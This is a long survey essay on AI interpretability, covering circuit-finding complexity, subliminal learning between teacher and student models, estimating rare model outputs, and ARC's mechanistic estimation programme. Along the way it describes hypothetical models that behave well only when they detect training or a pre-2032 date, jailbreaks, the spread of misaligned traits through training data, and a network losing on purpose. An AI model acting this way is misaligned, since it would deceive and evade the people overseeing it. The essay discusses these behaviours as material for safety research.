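People already know the basic laws of a neural network, since they wrote the program and can read every weight. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) warn in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that explanations of a network's small parts may be like quantum mechanics, while the questions people care about are more like biology or social science. It might be difficult or even impossible to answer those questions using explanations of the small parts.

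Anderson's point makes it unlikely that anyone will deduce a chatbot's character from its weights alone. But researchers can start from its behaviour instead. Biologists first observed that the heart pumps blood and then worked out how its parts do it, without having to derive the heart from physics. Kästner and Crook recommend the same approach for complex AI systems. Researchers would divide a behaviour into smaller functions, look for the part of the network that performs each one, and then put the parts back together to see how they interact.

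### Concepts that people may not share

Even a small and predictable network might work in a way that makes no sense to us. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that researchers are only assuming that AI systems reason through processes people can grasp.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend something close to that assumption. They propose that trained networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. Their argument starts from the world's regularities. An ideal pendulum, for example, follows a single equation, so the equation and the starting conditions can replace a long table of measurements. Training data come from the world and share its regularities, so a network that does well on new data must have learned some of them.

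Vafa's orbit experiment is a reason for caution, because a network may learn different regularities from the ones people expect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". Their claim is strongest for networks like Nanda's, which generalise because they have learned a real algorithm.

If a network does contain an explanation, researchers need to know when they have found it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a faithful explanation must match the network's activations at each layer as well as its outputs. This standard is sensible, but thousands of incompatible explanations of Méloux's tiny XOR network passed similar tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer in a footnote to an argument that each model has only one ideal explanation, but the reference is blank in the published paper.

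The remaining premise is that people could understand the explanation once they had it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if a network depends on it and people could never understand it, however well someone translated it. Explanatory Optimism is their name for the conjecture that such concepts are rare. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for a system's behaviour, and in its weak form, most of it. They think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true, but they say they offer no arguments for the conjecture.

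Imitating a network is much easier than understanding it. A clerk who works through a network's arithmetic with pencil and paper imitates it without understanding it. So the fact that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other may suggest that intelligences above some threshold can all understand one another, but it doesn't show that they can.

Experiments could provide better evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three tests for whether a pattern of activations represents some property. A researcher should be able to read the property from the pattern. Removing the pattern should make the network worse at its task, and inserting it should make the network treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it. A pattern would be a candidate for an alien concept if removing and inserting it had large, repeatable effects but nobody could say what it stood for.

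One could then try to teach people the concept. They would study many inputs that activate the pattern, with whatever tools and time they wanted, and try to predict which new inputs would activate it. If they succeeded, the concept was merely unfamiliar. If there were many important patterns that no one could learn to predict this way, Explanatory Optimism would look much less likely.

Failing to understand a network would not prove conclusively that it is too complex to understand. Networks that multiply looked disorderly for years, until researchers arranged the numbers by exponent. Research tools also have built-in assumptions. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are designed on the assumption that only a few features are active at once, so they may miss concepts that don't work that way. Researchers have had their clearest successes with small networks and with the readable parts of large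 ones, which is what both optimists and sceptics would expect at this stage.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Even if a network contains a readable circuit, someone has to find it. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard this is for multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made of layers of neurons without attention. Language models contain multi-layer perceptrons as well as attention, so the results are relevant to them too.

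Suppose a researcher wants the smallest set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network for one input. The obvious method is to try every set. A network with 16 neurons has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets, which a computer can check almost instantly. A network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible sets, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard. In other words, a method that always solved it quickly would also solve a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Using a network with few layers doesn't remove the difficulty. Nor does accepting a circuit that is slightly too large, if one wants a guarantee of how close it is to the smallest. Other tasks turned out to be harder or easier:

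| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find the smallest circuit that matches the network on one input | NP-hard |
| Find the smallest circuit that matches it on every possible input | At least as hard, and probably harder |
| Find the fewest neurons whose removal changes the output for one input | NP-hard |
| Find a circuit that matches on one input, and one neuron it can't do without | Fast |
| Find neurons that respond to one given set of inputs but not to another | Fast |

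A circuit with one indispensable neuron can be found quickly by removing neurons from the network one at a time until the output changes. The neurons present just before the last removal form the circuit, and the last neuron removed is indispensable to it. With 300 neurons, this takes at most 300 runs. But the circuit may include many neurons that contribute nothing, and it may fail on other inputs.

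A well-known automated method for finding circuits also removes one part at a time. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why it can find interesting circuits quickly but can't guarantee that they are minimal or work on new inputs. The DeepMind team's circuit in Chinchilla similarly did less well when the task's format changed.

These theorems are about the worst case. They imply that any fast method will fail on some networks, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. The proofs translate known hard problems into networks, so they don't show that a method will fail on networks that come from training. Programs often solve NP-hard problems well in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues show that researchers could use such programs for several of the tasks involving a single input. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they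 think the evidence so far is against it.

The theorems also don't show that a circuit is hard to understand once someone has found it. A difficult sudoku may take hours to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute. A person can also understand a circuit that contains a few more neurons than it needs.

### The price of a shorter explanation

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, asks how long an explanation has to be. Rao counts any simpler function that approximates the model as an explanation. The complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. If f is the model, g is the explanation and c is a fixed constant, the main theorem is

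if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

If an explanation's program is shorter than the shortest program that computes the model, the explanation must differ from the model on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so it could not be shorter than the shortest one.

Rao also proves a minimum for the error of a shorter explanation, but only on the input where it does worst. If the answers are yes or no, the explanation must be wrong on at least one input. The theorem doesn't establish how often it is wrong, which could be on one input in a trillion or on half of them.

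How much accuracy a shorter description loses depends on the model. Leaving the last 1% of entries out of a telephone directory makes it about 1% shorter, and it then fails for 1% of the people. When the contents are random, no description can be much shorter for the same loss of accuracy. Modular addition is at the other extreme, where one line of code matches Nanda's network almost every time. Nobody can calculate where a large language model falls between these extremes, because there is no general procedure for computing K.

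A short program can also be a bad explanation. The code and random seed that produced Nanda's network would probably fit into a few kilobytes, so the network is very simple when measured by program length. But nobody would learn from rerunning the training that the network adds by rotation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point about zip files, which are shorter than the originals but no easier to understand.

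Rao also argues that explanations get exponentially longer as a model takes more numbers as input. Dividing each number's range into ten steps and listing the model's output for every combination takes a table of 100 entries for two numbers and 10¹⁰⁰ entries for 100 numbers. This proves that a table of that length is enough, but it doesn't rule out a shorter explanation. For example, the average of 100 numbers depends on all of them, yet a one-line formula explains it. Rao offers a theorem that explanations can't be much shorter, but as stated it would also apply to a function that always outputs 0, which a tiny program matches exactly.

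The theorems rule out an explanation that is both much simpler than the simplest version of the model and right about every input, but they allow one of reasonable length that is right nearly all the time.

### Do more capable systems get harder to understand?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think complexity makes AI systems both more powerful and more opaque. If so, models will become harder to understand as companies improve them. A larger network has room for more facts and special cases, and the number of ways its parts might interact grows much faster than the number of parts.

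Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives a reason to hope that large networks are easier to understand than their size suggests. In image-recognition networks, features often come in families, such as detectors for the same shape at different angles, and the connections between them follow the same pattern. Some language models have neurons that seem to stand for "token X in language Y". With 1,000 tokens and 20 languages, there would be 20,000 such features, but a person could learn them all as one rule with two variables. Olah compares this to a database, which people can understand despite its size because its entries are organised.

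Olah also hopes to find larger structures in networks, comparable to the organs of an animal. In one study of image networks with some layers split into separate branches, similar neurons ended up in the same branch without researchers assigning them there. If the same features also recur in different networks, as many seem to in image recognition, researchers won't have to start again with each new model.

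Most of these examples come from image networks, and Olah says that similar structure has been much harder to find in language models. The likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using each neuron for several features. Sharing neurons causes the least interference when the features are unrelated, so training favours mixing unrelated features, which hides the families. Olah calls the whole programme extremely speculative and says it may not be enough without help from AI. The J-space that Anthropic described three years later may be the kind of structure he hoped for, but it covers only part of what a model does.

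A network can become more capable by learning better rules, which makes it easier to understand, or by learning more things, which makes it harder. When Nanda's network learned to add numbers it hadn't seen, it discarded its memorised answers and became easier to explain. A better model might similarly replace a collection of heuristics with a proper method for addition. But it would probably also have more skills, know more facts and use more concepts that people haven't thought of. Researchers might therefore understand each circuit more easily but still be further from understanding the whole model.

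Researchers could test this on models of different sizes from the same family. They would explain each one using the same method and the same length of explanation, then measure how much of the model's performance the explanation reproduces. If that share rose with model size, the evidence for Olah's hope would be much stronger.

Even then, people might need to understand more than the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that mechanistic interpretability explains a network in isolation, while people usually deal with a larger system in which the network may use tools, run many times on one problem or work with other AI agents. Understanding the network doesn't necessarily explain the system's behaviour, just as understanding each bird doesn't necessarily explain how the flock moves. If developers make AI more capable by adding to the system around the network, the system could become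 harder to explain even if the network stays just as easy to understand.

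## What do high-level descriptions leave out, and when does it matter?

Suppose a summary of an AI system's behaviour is right for 99.99% of inputs. If people use the system a billion times a day, the summary is wrong 100,000 times a day.

If a high-level description of a model is wrong 100,000 times a day, how much that matters depends on what the exceptions are. Exceptions to "the model replies in the user's language" mean that 100,000 people a day get a reply in the wrong language and have to ask again, while exceptions to "the model doesn't help people make weapons" mean that it helps people make weapons 100,000 times a day. Every copy of a model also has the same weights, so a rare condition such as a particular date could make all the copies fail at once, and a failure rate averaged over a year wouldn't show this.

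Testing can confirm a summary only up to a point. If a system fails each test with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all miss the problem is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

About 30,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion with the same confidence takes about three billion tests. Even then, the result applies only if future inputs resemble the tests, and they may not if circumstances change or someone searches for inputs that cause failures.

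### When the inputs change

Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice only when a question mixes Welsh and Spanish, and one question in a million does. Testers would probably never notice. But if a clinic in the Welsh-speaking part of Argentina starts using the model, one question in fifty might mix the two languages. The failure would then be 20,000 times more common, even though the model hadn't changed.

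*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) also considers models that look for clues about whether they are in training or in real use, and behave well only in training. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that checks every input for signs of the date. It behaves as its developers want until it concludes that the year is 2032, then does something completely different. Every test before 2032 would support the summary that the model is well behaved. Testers could give it newspapers with false dates, but a capable model might notice that the stories didn't fit together.

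### When someone looks for the exceptions

An image-recognition network may label nearly all ordinary photographs correctly, yet researchers can make it mislabel a photograph by changing the image too slightly for people to notice. These altered photographs are called adversarial images.

A simplified calculation shows why such small changes can have a large effect. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose the network's score for "cat" is a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01, and someone changes each number by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the signs of the changes are random, the effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by 0.01 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.04. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the effects add up, and the score rises by about 15. Real networks aren't weighted sums, but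 a ReLU network behaves like one within each of its flat pieces, so small changes can add up in a similar way.

Random testing would almost never find the second kind of change, because it would have to guess nearly all of the 150,528 signs correctly. An attacker with access to the weights can find it quickly by calculating the gradient, as in training, and using it to change the image instead of the weights.

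Language models are similarly vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Developers usually address this with adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that cause bad outputs and train the model to handle them properly. Wu and Hilton note that a model trained to resist inputs found by one search method generally gains little resistance to inputs found by others.

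The search doesn't have to be malicious. If a company uses a model to rate a million advertisements and runs the one with the highest score, it may well pick one that the model has badly overrated.

### Learning to like owls from lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which seemingly irrelevant detail turns out to matter. *Nature* published their study in 2026.

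The experiment uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's messages) telling it to love a certain animal. They ask it to continue lists of numbers such as "378, 232, 489, 550", discard any reply that contains anything except properly formatted numbers, and train the student on the rest. They never give the student the instruction about the animal. Finally, they ask the student questions such as "What is your favourite animal?"

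According to the Spanish news agency EFE (*Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*), student models trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured owls named the owl as their favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Harmful traits could spread in the same way. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers openly encouraged crime and violence, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning instead of numbers.

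The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student came from the same model, such as GPT-4.1 teaching GPT-4.1. If the numbers had encoded a message about owls that any reader could learn to decode, a different model should have been able to learn it too.

Both groups of students learned from lists of arbitrary three-digit numbers, but changing which numbers the lists contained raised the share of owl answers from 12% to over 60%. A description of what the training data meant would not have been enough to predict this, because both groups' lists meant equally little. If only the meaning mattered, the choice of numbers would have been irrelevant in Woodward's sense.

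The idea of language models as characters has the same difficulty, because someone who loves owls seems no more likely than anyone else to continue a list with 412. But the instruction to love owls slightly changes the probability the network gives each number. As a made-up example, if the owl-loving version of the model were 0.1% more likely than the original to produce each of 10,000 lists, it would be about 22,000 times more likely to produce the whole set. Someone could have used Bayes' theorem to predict the result, but only if they knew these probabilities, which depend on the quirks of one particular set of weights.

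#### One vector in the activations

Researchers first looked for the explanation in the numbers themselves. One group suggested that certain numbers and animals are entangled, so making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write "087". Another group found that the effect persisted without the entangled numbers, and attributed it to the places where teachers with different favourite animals would write different digits.

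Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked at the activations instead. They measured how the instruction to love an animal changed the teacher's activations on average, and how training on the numbers changed the student's:

v(teacher) = average of (activations with the instruction − activations with a neutral one)

v(student) = average of (activations after training − activations before training)

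The two vectors pointed in similar directions. Adding the student's vector to an untrained copy of the model made it favour the animal. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing the numbers, the students hardly picked up the preference.

On this account, adding the vector to a model makes it talk about cats, for example, and also shifts unrelated choices, such as the next digit, in ways peculiar to that model. The filter removes any mention of cats but leaves the shifts in the digits. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those shifts by learning the vector, and it then talks about cats too. In a different model, a vector for cats shifts the digits differently, so imitating the teacher's digits doesn't make that model talk about cats.

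The account also predicts which preferences will spread. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals on a model called Qwen. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the teacher's vector did not make the model favour the animal, and none of these four preferences spread to students.

This explanation is itself a high-level description, since it reduces a change across the whole network to a single vector. The failure to predict subliminal learning therefore came from describing the data by what the text means. A different abstraction does much better, though it still leaves something out. Undoing the change along the student's vector removed only a little over half of the preference, and Blank and colleagues don't claim to have explained the effect completely.

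#### A fragile effect

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is general. LoRA is a way to train a model further that uses fewer computing resources, because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. A setting called the rank determines how many weights it adds. In their experiments with Qwen, a preference for cats spread best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and neither spread when they trained all the original weights. Blank and colleagues also didn't find the effect when they trained all the weights.

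The effect also depended on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. At rank 32, training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers raised this to 50.4% when both training and testing used the standard system prompt, "You are Qwen". When the testers left the system prompt empty, the figure was only 12.9%. Changing "Qwen" to "Claude" in both training and testing strengthened the effect, which reached 75.8% at the best rank.

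Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. This is reassuring about accidental spread, but their conclusion may not hold for every system. Cloud and colleagues found the effect consistently in models they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its training method. The two later groups also disagree about Llama 3.1, where Blank and colleagues found the effect and Nief and colleagues did not.

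The effect is harder to summarise because it is fragile. Anyone who tested the wolf-loving student with an empty system prompt would have seen almost nothing unusual. Few people would think to record which company's name was in the instructions during training, yet that name largely determined the result.

### Outputs too rare to sample

If a system produces a disastrous output once in a billion uses, and people use it a billion times a day, it will do so about once a day. Wu and Hilton, at ARC, tried to estimate probabilities this small without running the model billions of times.

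They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and fed them eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or of hexadecimal digits. As a stand-in for the disaster, they used the event that the model rates a chosen token, such as "tree", the most likely next token. They picked tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs for each kind of text. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

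With that many runs, ordinary sampling has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of producing a one-in-a-billion event. The estimated probability will almost certainly be zero, just as it would be if the true probability were one in a trillion or the event were impossible.

One alternative, importance sampling, deliberately chooses inputs that are more likely to cause the event, then corrects for having done so. The formula is

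P(event) = average over x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × [1 if x causes the event, 0 if not]

Here p(x) is the normal probability of input x, and q(x) is its probability under the new sampling method. Suppose the new method makes every input that triggers the event 10,000 times more likely, and 1% of the inputs it samples trigger the event. Each of those inputs gets a weight of p(x)/q(x) = 1/10,000, so the estimated probability of the event is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million.

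The other approach uses the model's activations and doesn't require finding a triggering input. Wu and Hilton split each set of final activations into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. Hilton compares this to seeing a red triangle and a blue circle and inferring that red circles and blue triangles are possible. With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and a sorting trick lets them count with little compute how many would produce the token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

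Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. So far, searching for triggering inputs has worked better than extrapolating from the activations. But the search can fail completely. Some cryptographic functions scramble their input so thoroughly that finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, even though it is easy to estimate how often that output occurs by treating the function as random. Convincing a model that it is 2032 might be similarly hard. Hilton hopes that future methods could find the "is it 2032?" branch inside the network and show what would happen if the model took it, even if nobody could write a newspaper that convinced the model of the date. ARC has since moved on to simpler networks and to a conjecture, the matching sampling principle, that methods based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling.

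Later work weakens the case for importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it couldn't find an input that triggered them. Wu and Hilton had dealt with such zeros by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real system.

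Parulekar and Liu propose a method that reaches the rare event in stages. It starts from typical activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If one in ten gets through each of nine stages, the estimated probability is (1/10)⁹, or one in a billion. This method was usually more accurate than recombining activations when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. Recombination could do better when underestimates counted as much worse, because its errors tended to be overestimates, so someone trying to prevent a catastrophe might prefer it.

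All of these experiments concern single tokens in tiny models, but the failures that most worry Wu and Hilton probably involve long stretches of text or plans carried out in the outside world. They cite other researchers who have tried to estimate a language model's success rate on capability tests it rarely passes.

### Does compression lose the edge cases?

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle edge cases, unusual situations where no simple rule gives the right answer. A compressed explanation loses these cases, which are often where the risks arise. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who wrote that looking for explanations leads people towards general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions.

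The warning that compression loses edge cases fits much of the evidence, but not every compressed description. Rule 128 discards most of what happens under rule 146, yet it describes solid blocks correctly in every case. The trigonometric formula for Nanda's modular-addition network is far shorter than the network and performs slightly better. Compression loses edge cases only when the discarded details affect the answer to the question being asked.

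Hendrycks and Hiscott direct the argument at mechanistic explanations, but it applies equally to representation engineering, which they prefer. A researcher using that approach might look for a pattern that represents honesty by comparing a model's activations on many true and false statements and averaging the differences. Averaging discards what is specific to any one statement. If the pattern identifies 99% of lies, the other 1% are its edge cases, and the pattern doesn't show what they have in common.

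Findings from both approaches also may not hold on new data. The BERT neuron's apparent function held only for the first set of texts, and the student model's preference for wolves nearly disappeared when the testers removed the system prompt.

### Adjusting a property without explaining it

Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to set safety objectives, then measure and adjust a model's compliance at the level of its representations. They could reasonably reply that someone who can do this may not need to explain the individual cases. A water company, for example, adds chlorine and measures how much remains in the pipes. It doesn't have to identify every microbe, and the chlorine kills species that nobody has catalogued.

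Subliminal learning provides some evidence for this reply. Removing one vector kept nearly all of the preference for cats from spreading, so nobody had to work out which of the teacher's digits carried it. Similarly, in Nadaf's experiment, removing a single pattern during training stopped the misaligned answers.

This approach can help with edge cases that nobody has found. In latent adversarial training, developers look for harmful changes to a model's activations instead of harmful inputs, and train the model to behave well despite them. Wu and Hilton note that this can work even when triggering inputs are hard to find. For example, if developers could produce the activations that a newspaper would cause by convincing the model it is 2032, they might not have to invent the newspaper.

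Developers would still have to check that the adjustment worked, usually by testing a sample of inputs. Seeing no failures in a few thousand answers is encouraging, but the system could still fail once in every 10,000. The adjustment may also miss failures that work differently from the ones it targets, just as normal doses of chlorine fail to kill the parasite *Cryptosporidium*.

Mechanistic explanations don't currently solve this problem either, because they also leave part of the network unexplained. They might let researchers find a dangerous branch that no test had triggered, but for large models that is still mostly a hope.

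### When is a partial description enough?

One way to decide is to estimate the expected harm:

expected harm per day = uses per day × chance of failure × harm per failure

If a reply in the wrong language wastes a penny's worth of the user's time, 100,000 of them a day cost £1,000, which a company might reasonably accept. If a failure costs £1 billion and the system sends a billion replies a day, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per reply costs an average of £1 billion a day.

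A partial description works well when failures are common enough to measure, minor enough to tolerate, and likely to stay about as common as they were in testing. Scaling laws can help a company decide how much text to use in training, since an error of a few per cent in the loss does little harm. A rough account of a chatbot's character can help its developers choose training data, because they can test the result and try again. Partial descriptions are also useful for lowering the rate of a known fault and for finding faults that nobody expected.

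High-level descriptions are much less reliable as grounds for saying that a system will never do something. That claim needs more evidence if attackers will search for exceptions, if the model can tell when people are testing it, or if a single failure would be irreversible. Developers who train one model on another's output also need to know whether the two models share a starting point, because reading the output may not reveal what the model trained on it will learn.

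In these cases, people need either a reliable estimate of how often the exceptions occur or a safeguard that works even when the description is wrong, such as requiring human approval before the system does anything irreversible. An estimate becomes less reliable the more future inputs differ from those it was based on, so limits on what the system can do are safer when attackers are searching for exceptions or a single failure would be irreversible.

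## Does the understanding have to be held by a human?

A reliable estimate of how often an AI system will fail doesn't have to come from a person who understands the system. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* argues that trained networks will generally contain mathematical structures far too complex for anyone to understand fully, but that an algorithm might still be able to use a complete explanation of them. The explanation would be in a formal language, and could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. ARC calls this "full, algorithmic understanding" and contrasts it with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers aim for.

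Other researchers are training AI systems to study networks and answer questions about them in ordinary English. In either approach, a machine would keep track of the details and give a person an answer.

### Three conditions, each one in a million

ARC gives a simple example of how structure can help. Suppose a detector examines a model's outputs and reports catastrophes. Someone looks inside the detector and finds that it reports one only when three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one output in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

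10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Someone who only ran the model and counted catastrophes would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to see one. ARC says that about three million runs are enough for someone who knows the structure, a million for each condition. Three million is a bare minimum, because a one-in-a-million condition has a 37% chance of never occurring in a million runs. Measuring how often each condition occurs to within about 10% would take 100 million runs per condition, or 300 million in total, which is still over three billion times fewer than 10¹⁸.

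The estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If the second and third always hold when the first does, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. Measuring each condition separately wouldn't reveal the mistake, since each would still hold for one output in a million. Finding it requires knowing how the parts of the model interact. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one of ARC's researchers, describes the aim as dividing a model into simple pieces that "can't conspire against you".

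### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every network. According to its matching sampling principle, an algorithm given a suitable explanation of a network can estimate the network's average behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same computing time.

To write this in symbols, let M_θ be a network with weights θ, x a random input, π the explanation and G the estimator. The number ε sets how much error to allow. Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs takes a certain amount of time, and G has to finish in roughly that time with an error that satisfies

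(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)]

Here E is the average over all inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how widely the outputs spread around their average. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from sampling. If ε is 0.01, for example, sampling uses 10,000 runs. For a network that answers yes to half its inputs and no to the rest, the variance is 0.25, so G has to be within half a percentage point of the truth.

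As it stands, the explanation could cheat by containing the answer. ARC prevents this by giving the network a second input, c, which acts as a randomly chosen question. The requirement becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, but it has to be written without knowing c. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, too many to list the answers, so the explanation has to help with questions nobody chose in advance. This is similar to requiring an answer to any question about a system, except that G only has to be accurate on average.

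ARC also requires the estimator to be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of the word, but the main rule is that the estimator must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of about 1. ARC's estimator would give 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because nothing in its explanation connects those 100 inputs to the other 924, so its estimate for those stays at 0.

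That answer looks foolish, and it is badly wrong if the network always outputs 1. ARC replies that such a regularity would have a short explanation, and that an estimator given this explanation would answer 1. The rule is meant for models that might behave well only when tested, so good behaviour on 100 tests is weak evidence of how they behave otherwise.

An explanation can sometimes give a more accurate estimate than sampling. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits of input, but only the first ten affect its output, and it outputs 1 for about 49% of the possible settings of those ten. The explanation only has to include which bits matter. The estimator can then try all 1,024 settings of those bits and get the exact average, whereas an estimate from 1,024 random samples would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points.

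### Networks that haven't been trained

ARC has estimators that are competitive with sampling for several kinds of random problem. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers some of them, including estimating how often a random assignment of true and false satisfies a random logical formula.

Its best result so far is the one for wide networks with random weights. The estimator describes each layer's activations by their averages, their variances and the correlations between pairs, and adds correlations among larger groups if it needs more accuracy. It then calculates how the next layer changes all of these. For a network whose layers are n neurons wide, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* compares the growth in computing time:

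sampling: n²/ε²
ARC's best method: n/ε²

The proof holds when the number of layers is fixed and the allowed error is small enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. It often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC hadn't adapted the code to run efficiently on its hardware.

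The method did even better on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N runs of the network, it sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than one in N. If N is a million, such an event has a probability of one in 100 million, and a million random samples would miss it 99% of the time.

All of this depends on the weights being random. In a random network, the activations roughly follow bell curves, so a few averages and correlations describe them well. Training can make particular correlations among many neurons important, and the explanation would have to specify which ones the estimator should track. ARC compares its progress to a proof by induction, with random networks as the starting case. The next step is to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. An overview by an ARC researcher says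 there isn't "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes its plan as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

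### Can anyone find the explanation?

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt the second bet. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method could learn anything from its code except which outputs it gives for which inputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, studying them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants a second algorithm to run alongside the training and build up the explanation as the network learns. If this took as much computation as the training itself, it would double the total, which ARC considers worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe. But it wouldn't help with a finished model whose training nobody had recorded.

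The estimator also doesn't check whether the explanation is true. ARC defends this partly by arguing that some true explanations can't be verified quickly. For example, training might try many random sets of weights and keep one that behaves oddly by luck. An algorithm that tracked training could report this, but the weights alone wouldn't provide a short proof of it. Doing without such reports could multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights. ARC would instead rely on a guarantee that the whole procedure is accurate on average over many training runs, and so would anyone using the estimate.

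Some of the necessary facts aren't in the network. No analysis of a chatbot's weights can show how often people will ask it for homework help, so ARC accepts that it has to learn about the inputs from samples. ARC argues in its overview that this is safe because, although training may have shaped the model to fool us, nothing has shaped the outside world to do so. This argument is reasonable for ordinary users but less convincing for attackers, who choose their inputs to cause failures.

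### An explanation of chess that doesn't mention the rules

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked what an explanation of a chess-playing network would look like. Someone replied on ARC's behalf that the explanation should let an estimator predict how often the network would beat a particular opponent from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. It would not explain the rules of chess to a human.

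Suppose the network sometimes decides to lose on purpose. The estimator would give the network a lower chance of winning in those games, but it would not report that the network had stopped trying, because it has no concept of trying. One could look for an attempted takeover in the same way, by estimating how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong. That estimate should rise when the attempt begins.

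The commenter concluded that ARC's method would efficiently answer questions that could in theory be settled by testing the network, but for which testing is too inefficient to be feasible. That would be extremely useful. But someone who reads that the chance of winning has fallen from 80% to 30% still doesn't know why it fell. They could find out more by asking further questions, as long as they knew which ones to ask.

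### Assistants that read activations

An AI assistant could give its answers in words instead of numbers. Researchers have already built agents from general-purpose language models to propose and test explanations of a network's activations. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, think such agents are limited because the underlying models weren't trained for this work. The team trained an assistant specifically to predict another model's behavior from that model's activations.

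The model they studied was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. The assistant has two parts. An encoder takes 4,096 activations for each token and reduces them to 16 active concepts out of a possible 32,768. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with some extra trained weights, receives only those concepts and a question in English, so a person can trace its answer back to a short list of concepts. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pick concepts useful for many questions.

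Training started with ordinary web text, so nobody had to label any activations. Llama processed 32 tokens of a passage, the encoder received the activations from the last 16, and the decoder learned to predict the next 16 tokens. Huang and colleagues then trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as the user's job or marital status. They trained it on 78 attributes and kept two others, age and gender, for testing.

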